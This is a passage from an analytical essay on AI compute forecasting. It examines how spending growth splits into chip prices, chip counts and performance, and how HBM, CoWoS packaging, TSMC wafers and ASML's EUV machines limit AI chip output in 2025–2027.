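Individual tests show larger gaps. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays real sessions of AI coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. In results reported by Wccftech, a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold difference, although the GB300 counts as only 2.5 times as powerful in 8-bit H100e. Per megawatt, the number of agents rose 24-fold, from 2,600 to 61,400.

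These ratios apply to one kind of work with a strict speed requirement. When a system barely meets the requirement, a moderate gain in speed can let it serve many more agents. Artificial Analysis also attributes some of Blackwell's lead to its larger, closely connected racks, which let operators process prompts and generate answers on different groups of chips. Multiplying the number of GB300s by 41 to get H100-equivalents would therefore be a mistake.

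The benchmark's per-megawatt figures also use the power that the processors and their memory draw during the test, not the rated maximum, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Dividing agents per megawatt by agents per chip gives about 1,070 GB300s or 1,860 H200s per megawatt. That is roughly 940 watts per GB300 and 540 per H200, compared with rated maximums of 1,400 and 700. A split based on rated watts would therefore overstate the power in use, and by more for the GB300 than for the H200.

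### Finer measures or one simple one

The argument for finer measures is that peak FLOP/s can badly underestimate progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built the index for this reason. The problem could get worse as designs diverge. A chip with all its memory on the die, like those of Cerebras, has no HBM bandwidth, but it can read its memory much faster than a GPU can read its own.

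An index of useful work depends on which work its designers choose. The research firm SemiAnalysis used to test chips with single requests of fixed length. It has since added tests based on coding agents, whose sessions have many turns, long prompts and frequent use of other software. A chip's rank can change with the test, and old chips may have no results on the new test. By contrast, manufacturers have published peak FLOP/s for almost every AI chip, which makes it possible to compare generations many years apart.

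Peak FLOP/s may also be a good enough measure over longer periods. Epoch AI projected that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size would grow about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long prompts, the same rate as computing power. Bandwidth was growing faster than computing power in its data, so computing speed would eventually limit capacity.

Epoch AI's projection seems to conflict with Li's finding that capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing power, but the two cover different periods. The projection starts from racks of Blackwell chips and runs to 2032. Li's figure covers a year in which these racks were replacing older systems, and the gain from connecting 72 chips in a rack won't recur every year. Li expects growth to slow. Peak FLOP/s would have been a poor guide to how many more agents the world could run in 2026, but it is almost the only measure available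 for comparing 2026 with 2016.

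## When higher spending means higher prices, not more chips

Suppose buyers pay $30,000 each for 1 million AI chips. The next year they pay $40,000 each for 1.5 million chips, each with 1.4 times the peak FLOP/s of the earlier ones. Spending doubles from $30 billion to $60 billion and the total peak FLOP/s purchased rises 2.1-fold, so peak FLOP/s per dollar improves by only 5%.

In the spending split, spending accounts for 93% of the logarithmic growth. A reader might conclude that nearly all the growth came from making more chips. But factories made only 1.5 times as many, which accounts for 55%. The difference comes from the price, which appears in both factors:

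*spending = number of chips × average price*

*FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per chip ÷ average price*

The price cancels when we multiply the two, so a price rise shifts growth from the second factor to the first without changing output.

### Nvidia's rising average price

Based on sales estimates from Epoch AI, Nvidia's average price rose by almost half between the first three quarters of 2024 and the same period in 2025.

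| Nvidia AI chips, first three quarters | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $57 billion | $104 billion | 1.8× |
| Chips | 2.6 million | 3.3 million | 1.25× |
| Average price | $21,800 | $31,800 | 1.46× |
| Logic dies | 2.6 million | 5.3 million | 2.0× |
| Computing power (8-bit H100e) | 2.1 million | 6.0 million | 2.9× |

Spending grew much faster than the number of chips because the average price per chip rose. Epoch AI uses one fixed price for each chip model, so the average rose only because the sales mix changed, mainly as customers moved from the H100, at $25,000, to Blackwell chips, at $37,000 or $43,000.

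Spending was a better guide to the amount of silicon. A Blackwell chip has two dies but costs less than twice as much as an H100, so the average price per die fell by 11%. The 2024 essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from Situational Awareness, suggests that Nvidia kept Blackwell cheap to crush its competition.

The earlier move from the A100 to the H100 had the opposite effect, roughly doubling the price per die. How closely spending tracks the amount of silicon bought therefore depends on how Nvidia prices each generation.

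### From production cost to selling price

A B200, the first Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The high-bandwidth memory costs $2,900, advanced packaging $1,100 and the two logic dies together less than $960. The rest pays for circuit boards, power delivery and testing, and for the dies and memory that manufacturers lose when packaging fails.

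Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin on the chip, the share of the price left after production costs, at around 80%. The margin covers research, software and sales as well as profit. When it is this high, a change in the margin can affect the price more than a change in production costs. If Nvidia accepted a 60% margin on the same chip, the price would halve and FLOP/s per dollar would double.

Nvidia's margins have differed between chip generations. SemiAnalysis put the H100's margin above 85% and attributed it to Nvidia's pricing power. The margin Nvidia actually earns on Blackwell is probably below 80%, since Epoch AI expects it to make less on the boards and server trays in which it sells most of these chips.

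Margins also differ between companies. In Epoch AI's sales data, Google pays Broadcom about $11,700 for a TPUv7, or $5,000 per H100e, while a B200 costs $14,600 per H100e. If $10 billion of orders moved from the B200 to the TPUv7, the money would buy almost three times as much computing power, even though neither chip had improved. Part of the price gap exists because Google does much of the design work itself, and the price it pays Broadcom doesn't include the cost of that work.

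Wafer prices have little direct effect on chip prices. If TSMC charged 20% more per wafer, the B200's logic dies would cost at most $190 more, or 0.5% of the chip's selling price. Wafer prices have a larger effect on estimates of wafer output. Epoch AI's count of TSMC's N3 wafers for 2025 assumes a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer and is about 8% above SemiAnalysis's count. If SemiAnalysis's count is right, the average N3 wafer cost about $21,600.

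Forecasters who start from spending on whole data centers also need to know what share goes to chips. *Situational Awareness* puts it at about half, while Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) puts it at 60–70%. On a budget of $100 billion, the difference between 50% and 70% is $20 billion of chips. The share doesn't affect the growth rate as long as it stays constant.

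Patel and Dean also estimated that about $6 billion of TSMC's capital spending, spread over the life of the equipment, supported $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. Nvidia's revenue could therefore change by tens of billions of dollars without much change in the number of fabs.

Higher prices may still lead to more output. Patel and Dean suggest that cloud companies could pay their suppliers unusually high margins to get them to expand. Power generation, for example, makes up only about 7% of a data center's cost, so paying twice as much for it could be worthwhile if the power arrived sooner. In such a case, output would rise a year or more after spending.

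### Memory prices in 2026 and 2027

Memory is the fastest-growing part of production cost. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Much of the extra HBM spending bought more memory per chip, since a B200 has 2.4 times as much as an H100.

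Memory prices rose in 2026. Samsung was reportedly raising the price of DRAM, the memory used to make HBM, for the fourth quarter in a row, this time by about 20%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026). HBM prices follow with a delay because suppliers usually set them once a year (Kwon, *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*, 2026). Kwon reports that the investment firm Bernstein expects the price of HBM4, the newest generation, to double in 2027 while total HBM shipments grow by about 50%. If all HBM doubled in price, spending on it would triple, but chip designers would get only 1.5 times as much memory.

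Park (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, reports a similar forecast from the research firm TrendForce that the average price of HBM will rise by 121% in 2027. Part of that increase reflects higher quality, because buyers are moving to HBM4, which is faster and more expensive. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites HBM4's higher production costs among the causes, with demand for Nvidia's Rubin and long-term contracts that tie up DRAM capacity.

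If the memory in a B200 became 121% more expensive, the chip's production cost would rise by $3,500, or 55%. The effect on buyers would depend on how Nvidia adjusted its price. If Nvidia added only the $3,500 to a price of $37,000, the price would rise by 9.5%. If it kept the same percentage margin, the price would rise by 55%, and FLOP/s per dollar would fall by 35%.

Nvidia has reportedly told large customers that its AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to *Nvidia’s 15% AI Server Price Hike* (2026), an article in the Asian technology newsletter AsiaAI.FYI. The increase covers servers with existing Blackwell chips as well as new Rubin ones. Buyers of Blackwell servers would pay more for the same hardware, getting 13% less computing power per dollar.

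Large buyers have already included higher prices in their budgets. Microsoft's forecast of $190 billion in capital spending for fiscal 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI. Treating the whole $190 billion as equipment bought at the old prices would overestimate the amount of equipment by 15%. Meta also cited component prices when it raised its 2026 forecast by $10 billion.

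Expensive memory may also change chip designs. Park reports that designers are considering HBM stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12. Each stack would hold a third less memory, but since the smaller stacks cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, each would cost only 20–27% less. The same supply of memory dies would fill 1.5 times as many stacks, so if HBM were the only limit, manufacturers could make 50% more chips with the same peak FLOP/s each. Total computing power would rise by 50%, but each chip would have less memory for running large models.

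### Nesov and Dean on profit margins

If high margins hold down FLOP per dollar today, falling margins could raise it later. Dean and another forecaster disagreed in 2025 about how much this matters.

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest AI training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth came from larger budgets, since FLOP/s per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year. At the current pace, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $770 billion would probably be unaffordable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

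Once budgets stopped growing, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement would remain. Computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Growing that much again would take 22 years, until about 2050.

A commenter with the username romeo replied that this split depends on chip designers' profit margins. This is almost certainly Romeo Dean, since other comments from the account discuss writing AI 2027 and the reply uses Dean's annual growth rates for chip area (1.65-fold) and performance per unit of area (1.35-fold). He multiplied these by 1.5-fold annual growth in the share of the world's chips that goes to one training run, which gives about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's 3.55.

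The two forecasts differed more for the period after the slowdown. Dean expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of area 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year, compared with Nesov's 1.4-fold. Dean suggested that Nesov had assumed constant margins, whereas margins should collapse when investment slows. But Dean added that this collapse could happen only once and didn't fully explain the difference.

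Nesov answered with a cost breakdown for a system of 100,000 H100s:

| Item | Cost per H100 |
|---|---|
| Server, including the chip | $33,800 |
| Networking | $10,200 |
| Land, buildings, cooling and power | $5,000 |
| Total | $49,000 |

Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, removing that profit would save just over $30,000, or 62% of the total. The same budget would then buy about 2.6 times as much computing power. Hardware progress of 1.4-fold a year takes around 2.8 years to deliver the same gain, so lower margins would shorten a 22-year wait by less than three years. If margins fell before 2030, they would speed up growth this decade and make the later slowdown look sharper.

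Dean then questioned Nesov's assumption that budgets would stop growing altogether. Nesov compared the largest investment projects of the dot-com boom, which cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the roughly $80 billion a year that the largest technology companies could afford 25 years later. Allowing for similar growth in AI budgets moved the projected date of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045.

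After Nesov's revision, both forecasts put total growth at about 1.55-fold a year (1.3 × 1.2 for Dean, 1.1 × 1.4 for Nesov). Nesov accepted this as an average but expected a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth. Both forecasts assume that AI brings no transformative advance before 2045, an assumption Nesov did not particularly expect to hold.

Dean's and Nesov's versions agree only on total growth. More chips account for 59% of the logarithmic growth in Dean's version, while higher spending accounts for 22% in Nesov's. If the largest systems kept a constant share of the world's chips, both versions could be true only if a dollar bought about 17% more chip area each year. At that rate, a given area would cost roughly a fifteenth as much in 2045 as in 2028. Removing an 80% margin would reduce the price only to a fifth, and Nesov expected no fall in the manufacturing cost per unit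 of area, because wafers are getting more complicated.

The two versions more likely describe different things. Nesov was writing about one company's spending and Dean about worldwide chip production, and the two can grow at different rates. Nesov doubted that a single company's share of the world's chips was a meaningful number.

Dean later estimated that falling Nvidia margins would bring a one-time fourfold gain in chip area per dollar. Nesov replied that these margins make up only about 25% of a data center's cost. Without them, the same budget would buy 1.33 times as much, which equals about ten months of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Nesov also cited SemiAnalysis figures that put Nvidia's products at $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Even if Nvidia gave them away, the same money would build only 1.8 times as much.

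Lower margins can't sustain growth for decades, as Nesov says, but over one or two years a change in margins can easily outweigh a 1.4-fold trend. The reported increases for 2027 suggest that prices may rise before they fall. Some of the money may also go to different companies. If memory makers raise their prices and Nvidia absorbs part of the increase, Nvidia's margin shrinks but buyers still pay more.

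### How economists separate price from quality

Statistical agencies face the same problem with every product that improves. One solution is a matched-model index, which compares the price of the same model at two dates and averages the changes over many models. It works well when the price of an existing product rises, as was reported for Blackwell servers.

A price index that compares only chips sold in both years can miss the gain from new models. Suppose the H100 costs $25,000 in both years and the B200 goes on sale in the second year at $37,000. The index shows no change because only the H100 is available in both years, although the lowest price per H100e has fallen by 41%. The index would capture this gain only if the H100's price fell to compete with the B200's.

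A hedonic index instead estimates what buyers pay for each feature. A simple version for AI chips would fit this equation to the prices of many models in two years:

*ln(price) = a + b × ln(FLOP/s) + c × ln(memory) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)*

Here *b* and *c* measure how much the price rises with speed and memory, and *d* is the change in the logarithm of the price for a chip with the same features. For example, Epoch AI lists the B300 at $43,000 and the B200 at $37,000. The two chips have equal 8-bit speed, but the B300 has about 50% more memory and costs 16% more. The extra memory would explain the whole price difference if *c* were 0.37, but with a lower *c*, part of the difference would count as a price increase.

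According to *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), the economist William Nordhaus rejected hedonic indexes for computers because they adjust for a fixed list of technical features, even though which features affect performance, and how much each is worth, changes over time. He instead divided cost by standardized operations per second, and found that computing had become cheaper much faster than official US statistics showed.

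Coyle and Hampton extended this approach to 2022. For ordinary processors (CPUs), they used four standard benchmark scores. These measure the speed of a single task and the number of tasks finished in a given time, for both whole numbers and numbers with a fractional part. They matched the scores to inflation-adjusted chip prices and estimated a separate trend for each period. For GPUs, they used Epoch AI's data on FLOP/s per dollar. The table gives their logarithmic rates as annual percentages. The official index covers semiconductors and related parts.

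| Period | Cost of CPU computing | Cost of GPU computing | Official US price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | −36% | – | −6% |
| 2005–2015 | −19% | −28% (from 2006) | −5% |
| 2015–2022 | −3% | −17% | −3% |

The official index missed most of the fall in CPU costs before 2015. After that, the index and the average CPU cost fell at about the same rate, but trends differed widely between benchmarks. The cost of finishing many whole-number tasks fell by 11% a year, while the cost of speed on a single task with fractional numbers rose by 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have contributed to that rise.

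They also combined CPUs and GPUs in one index, but had to assume how much people used each because they had no data. The index showed costs falling by 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs reached 5% of use by 2022, and by 17% a year if GPUs reached 50%.

### Repairing the spending split

An economist would correct spending by dividing it by a price index, which gives real spending. In the example at the start of this section, spending doubled and computing power rose 2.1-fold. Suppose that the first year's model also stayed on sale and its price rose by 10%, to $33,000. The split then depends on which price we use:

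| Price used to adjust spending | Change in price | Growth in real spending | Growth in FLOP/s per real dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0× | 1.05× |
| Price of the same model | +10% | 1.82× | 1.16× |
| Average price per chip | +33% | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Price per FLOP/s | −5% | 2.1× | 1.0× |

If we adjust spending by the price per FLOP/s, real spending by definition grows exactly as fast as computing power, so none of the growth is attributed to better chips. A hedonic index would give the same result if FLOP/s were the only feature it included and price rose in proportion to FLOP/s. Adjusting by the average price per chip instead recovers the split based on chip counts, but calculating that average requires the number of chips, which is what we were trying to infer from spending.

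The most useful correction is to adjust spending for changes in the price of the same chip model, which removes inflation on unchanged chips. The adjusted spending still grows faster than the number of chips because buyers have moved to a more expensive model. To separate that effect, a forecaster needs to know how many chips of each model buyers bought.

The main obstacle to building a price index for AI chips is a lack of price data. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, and Epoch AI's sales data use one price per model for all years. A matched-model index built from these data would therefore show no inflation, even if Nvidia raised its prices. A hedonic index would need prices for many different chips, but Nvidia dominates the market with a few models. The speed and memory of these models also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to estimate the value of each separately.

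Even one reliable price comparison for the same model would improve a forecast. If Blackwell servers do cost 15% more in 2027 and spending on them doubles, buyers will get 1.74 times as many servers.

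## When one manufacturing change raises both chip output and performance

In October 2026 TSMC announced another fab for 3 nm (N3) chips in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due to start in the first half of 2028. Until then it is moving some of its 5 nm (N5) capacity to 3 nm, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). The new fab will add wafers with denser chips than the N5 wafers used for Nvidia's Blackwell. Moving existing capacity gives designers more 3 nm silicon without adding a fab.

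Fab expansion and technical progress are often the same event, but splitting growth into more chips and better chips assumes they are separate. As a result, different methods of splitting growth count a change that does both differently.

### A denser node

Suppose a new node fits 1.7 times as many transistors into the same area, and a chip's speed rises in proportion to its transistors. The designer can keep the die at its old size and make it 1.7 times as fast. Or the designer can shrink the old design and get 1.7 times as many dies from each wafer. If a wafer held 60 dies before, and we ignore defects, the result is:

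| | Dies per wafer | Speed per die | Speed per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old node | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| New node, same die size | 60 | 1.7 | 102 |
| New node, smaller die | 102 | 1 | 102 |

The count split attributes all the growth to better chips if the die stays large, and all of it to more chips if the die shrinks. The area split gives the same result for both designs, because the wafer's area hasn't changed and each square millimeter provides 1.7 times as much computing power.

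With defects, the area split isn't quite so neutral. Yields at advanced nodes are typically 50–85% and fall as dies get larger, according to Epoch AI. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a single one ruins a die:

*yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)*

If 60% of the large dies work, this formula predicts that 74% of the small ones will. The wafer then yields either 36 working large dies with a combined speed of 61 or about 76 working small dies with a combined speed of 76. The small design also yields 23% more working die area. The area split counts this gain as quantity, even though the fab processed the same wafer.

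AI chip designers mostly keep their dies large anyway. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explains that data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. Spreading a model over more small chips therefore slows it down. The H100's die is already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, 26 by 33 mm. So for AI chips, a denser node tends to show up in the count split as better chips rather than more chips.

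Increasing density can also reduce output. The first version of N3, called N3B, had yield problems and was too expensive for the density it offered, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. More customers adopted N3E, a relaxed version that needs far fewer steps on the most advanced lithography machines.

### Yield

If the share of working dies rises from 60% to 80%, the same wafers supply 1.33 times as many chips without a new fab or chip design. In the count split, this is an increase in the number of chips. In the area split, quantity rises if the forecaster measures the area of working dies, which also grows by a third. If the forecaster measures wafer area, which stays the same, performance per unit of area rises instead.

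Some changes that raise yield also lower performance per chip. A designer can sell dies that have a few faulty blocks by switching those blocks off. If accepting dies with 8% of their circuits disabled raises the yield from 60% to 80%, and every die ships with the same reduced rating, total computing power rises 1.23-fold. The count split shows this as 1.33 times as many chips, each with 92% of the original performance.

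Yield can't keep adding to growth for long, since a fab that reaches 80% can get at most 25% more output from further gains. Packaging has even less room to improve. TSMC reported yields consistently above 98% for a large version of CoWoS, according to TrendForce. Even rare packaging failures matter, because each one also destroys the logic dies and memory in the package. Blackwell's version of CoWoS started with low yields. A change to the masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) had fixed the problem by late 2024, a technical improvement whose only effect was to increase output.

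### New and converted fabs

TSMC's output of 3 nm wafers is set to rise from 120,000–130,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, according to *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). Some of the increase comes from new fabs and some from converted 5 nm tools. Each 3 nm wafer gained by conversion replaces a 5 nm wafer, so conversion doesn't raise the combined output of the two nodes.

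Moving to a denser node may even reduce wafer output, because denser nodes usually need more steps per wafer. The scarcest steps use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Patel estimates that a 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. That is about 590,000 passes a year, enough for 29,500 wafers. If a denser node needed 25 passes per wafer, the same machine could process only 23,600 wafers a year, 20% fewer. With 1.7 times the performance per unit of area, total computing power would still rise 1.36-fold. The area split would correctly show a smaller area of silicon with higher performance per unit of area, but a forecaster who projected the performance gain and assumed constant wafer output would overestimate total computing power by 25%.

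Better lithography machines let a fab make more chips and more advanced ones. Patel expects an EUV machine to cost $400 million by 2028, up from $150 million for the first ones, and to be more than twice as capable. Newer machines process more wafers per hour and align successive layers more precisely, which denser nodes require.

### Capacity from phones and older fabs

AI chips can also take wafers from other products. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis projection that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

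Combined with the reported production plan, this projection implies that the number of N3 wafers for AI chips will grow 1.9-fold from 2026 to 2027, if total N3 output stays at 210,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2027. Average monthly output would grow 1.33-fold, from about 153,000 wafers to 203,000, and AI's share would grow 1.43-fold. Reallocation from other products would therefore account for 56% of the logarithmic growth in AI wafers. After 2027, AI's share could grow at most another 1.16-fold.

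SemiAnalysis's own projection suggests that some N3 capacity used for phones and PCs could still shift to AI chips, although Patel said in the interview that phones and PCs had no more capacity to spare. Apple is moving its phone chips to 2 nm, and expensive memory is weakening demand for phones. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers now going to smartphones would make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPUs. In a split between chip count and performance per chip, the same wafers would therefore add about twice as many chips to the count if they were used for TPUs instead of Rubin GPUs.

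In memory production, reallocation takes more away from other products. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and HBM4 takes even more, according to The Decoder. If a memory maker switches wafers from phones to AI chips, phones lose about three gigabytes for every gigabyte that AI chips gain.

Patel thinks that AI companies might also use 7 nm lines in older fabs if computing power became valuable enough, despite the higher cost and electricity use. If this doubled the area of AI silicon, but the added silicon had only 40% of the performance of the rest per unit of area, total computing power would rise 1.4-fold. Average performance per unit of area would fall by 30%, even though no individual chip had become worse.

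### Output as the minimum of three inputs

All these changes raise output only if the input they affect is the one in short supply. A chip needs logic wafers, packaging and HBM in fixed amounts, so the scarcest of them sets the number of chips:

*chips = the smallest of (wafers ÷ wafers per chip), (packaging ÷ packaging per chip) and (HBM ÷ HBM per chip)*

The amounts per chip include losses from imperfect yields. Suppose the world has enough wafers for 8 million chips, enough packaging for 4 million, and 240 million GB of HBM. The old chip uses 80 GB of HBM. A new chip is twice as fast and needs 160 GB, but uses the same amount of silicon and packaging.

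| | Chips that HBM allows | Chips made | Speed per chip | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 3 million | 3 million | 1 | 3 million |
| New chip | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 2 | 3 million |
| New chip, twice the HBM supply | 3 million | 3 million | 2 | 6 million |
| New chip, three times the HBM supply | 4.5 million | 4 million | 2 | 8 million |

The new chip doubles performance and halves the number of chips, so total computing power stays the same. A forecaster who projected the two factors separately would have expected the equivalent of 6 million old chips. Raising the yield of logic dies from 60% to 80% would not increase the total. There would be enough wafers for 10.7 million chips instead of 8 million, but still only enough memory for 1.5 million.

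In the last row, tripling the HBM supply raises output only 2.7-fold because packaging becomes the limit. If the packaging and HBM supplies were enough for the same number of chips, doubling either one alone would add nothing, while doubling both would double output. We would then have equal reason to credit all of the growth to packaging or all of it to HBM.

Real chips show the same trade-off between memory per chip and the number of chips. The next table gives the output from 80 million gigabytes of HBM if HBM is the only constraint. It treats all generations of HBM as interchangeable and measures speed in 8-bit operations.

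| Chip | HBM per chip | Chips made | Speed per chip (H100 = 1) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.00 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 567,000 | 1 | 0.57 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 417,000 | 2.5 | 1.04 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 278,000 | 2.5 | 0.69 million |

Moving from the H100 to the B300 makes each chip 2.5 times as fast but reduces total peak FLOP/s by 31%. Designers may still prefer the B300 because its extra memory is valuable for running large models. But there are fewer chips partly because each one performs better, so multiplying the performance gain by a separate forecast of the number of chips would give the wrong total.

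### Which input was scarce in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, packaging and HBM as the three main limits on AI chip production, all in tight supply since 2023. Which of the three is tightest has changed several times.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the following quarter, by Epoch AI's estimates. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to 85% in early 2025 and 97% at the end of that year. This suggests that the limit on chip output shifted from packaging to memory during 2025.

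However, the shares are an imperfect measure of scarcity. The four companies' low share of HBM in late 2024 doesn't mean that memory was plentiful, because Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. The 97% share a year later overstates scarcity because it includes memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet put into chips. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia added about $1 billion of HBM to this stock in the last quarter of 2025, or 9% of the market. Without it, the share would have been about 88%, barely above the figure for packaging. Epoch AI trusts its annual estimates more than its quarterly ones.

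In 2026 logic wafers became scarce too. SemiAnalysis calls TSMC's N3 (3 nm) capacity one of the biggest limits, if not the biggest. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January that chips, not power, were in short supply. In April TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the CoWoS shortage had persisted and 3 nm capacity had tightened further. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all short by September.

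Shortages of several inputs at once can result from coordinated planning. Packaging lines are useless without dies to package, so companies have reason to expand both together. Patel describes how TSMC checked with makers of circuit boards and memory before giving Nvidia more wafers. When demand exceeds a plan like this, the inputs tend to run short together.

Suppliers can also expand some inputs faster than others. TSMC may raise CoWoS capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, according to 정. Capacity would then have grown 1.55-fold a year from the roughly 70,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025. Patel says fabs take longer to expand, and production of the machines inside them is even harder to increase.

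### The limit from lithography

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year and ASML was looking for ways to expand further. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (Xinhua, 2026).

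Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. By Patel's estimate, one gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory. The 3 nm wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Each machine can do 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of systems a year requires about three and a half machines.

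The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. ASML was making about 70 a year, and Patel expected output to rise to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines made nothing else.

ASML's later plans raise this estimate only modestly. If EUV output grew by 30% in both 2027 and 2028, from 70 machines a year to 118, and then stayed there, the total in 2030 would be about 790 machines, enough to make chips for 226 GW a year. A large rise in production changes the total slowly because fabs keep using their old machines. Patel also left out improvements in speed for simplicity. If the average machine became 30% faster, the 700 machines in the original estimate could make enough chips for 260 GW a year.

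The Europe 2031 forecast builds on Patel's estimate, so it isn't an independent check. It stays within the 390–430 GW of AI chips that EUV machines could make from 2026 to 2031 using only half of their capacity.

The lithography limit is far above current production. At the 550 watts per H100e that Dean projected for Rubin, 200 GW is about 360 million H100e a year, roughly ten times the likely output for 2026. Reaching that by 2030 would take growth of about 1.8-fold a year, or 1.5-fold to reach half of it if AI chips got only half of the machines' capacity. Designs better than Rubin would allow more computing power, since Patel's limit applies only to the number of wafers.

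Patel's figures also imply that wafers and memory trade off differently over longer periods. When HBM lines are fixed, doubling the memory per chip halves the number of chips that can be made. But EUV machines can make either logic or memory, and ASML can sell new ones to whichever company needs them. Memory accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV passes needed for a gigawatt. Doubling the memory per chip would raise the total to about 2.8 million, so if lithography were the only limit, the number of chips would fall by a little over a quarter instead of by half.

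### Using the scarce input as the unit

A forecaster can still split growth sensibly by measuring quantity in units of the scarce input:

*total computing power = supply of the scarce input × FLOP/s per unit of that input*

In the example of the chip that needs twice the memory, HBM supply and FLOP/s per gigabyte both stay the same. This is the right result, because total computing power didn't grow either. Li and Bye's forecast similarly counts future chips by HBM shipments.

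The method affects how we interpret the growth in 2025. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much of each input the four large US chip designers used in 2024 and 2025, alongside the roughly 2.7-fold growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold.

| Unit of quantity | Growth in quantity | Growth in performance per unit | Quantity's share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2.6× | 1.04× | 96% |
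| Logic wafers | 2.3× | 1.2× | 82% |
| CoWoS packaging | 2.1× | 1.3× | 73% |

If HBM was the limit, almost all the growth came from more memory and hardly any from getting more FLOP/s out of each unit of it. Measured by number of chips, quantity accounted for only 15% of Nvidia's growth that year. The shares in the table are probably somewhat too high, because the estimates include inputs for chips that Nvidia hadn't sold. They also measure each input in dollars, so a move to a more expensive type of memory or packaging counts as an increase in quantity.

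This approach works best when the same input limits output for the whole period. If a different input becomes the limit, some of the first goes unused and performance looks worse than it is. When the HBM supply triples in the earlier example, packaging limits output to 4 million chips and a ninth of the memory is left over. FLOP/s per gigabyte supplied therefore falls by 11%, even though the chip is the same. For 2025, a forecaster would have to use packaging as the unit for the first months and HBM for the rest, then multiply the growth rates together. The quarterly data are hardly good enough for that.

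When several inputs are scarce, as in 2026, designers can save one by using more of another. With memory scarce and expensive, for instance, they could use smaller HBM stacks, which would raise FLOP/s per gigabyte. This would count as a technical gain in the split, but the gain would disappear if memory became plentiful and designers went back to larger stacks.

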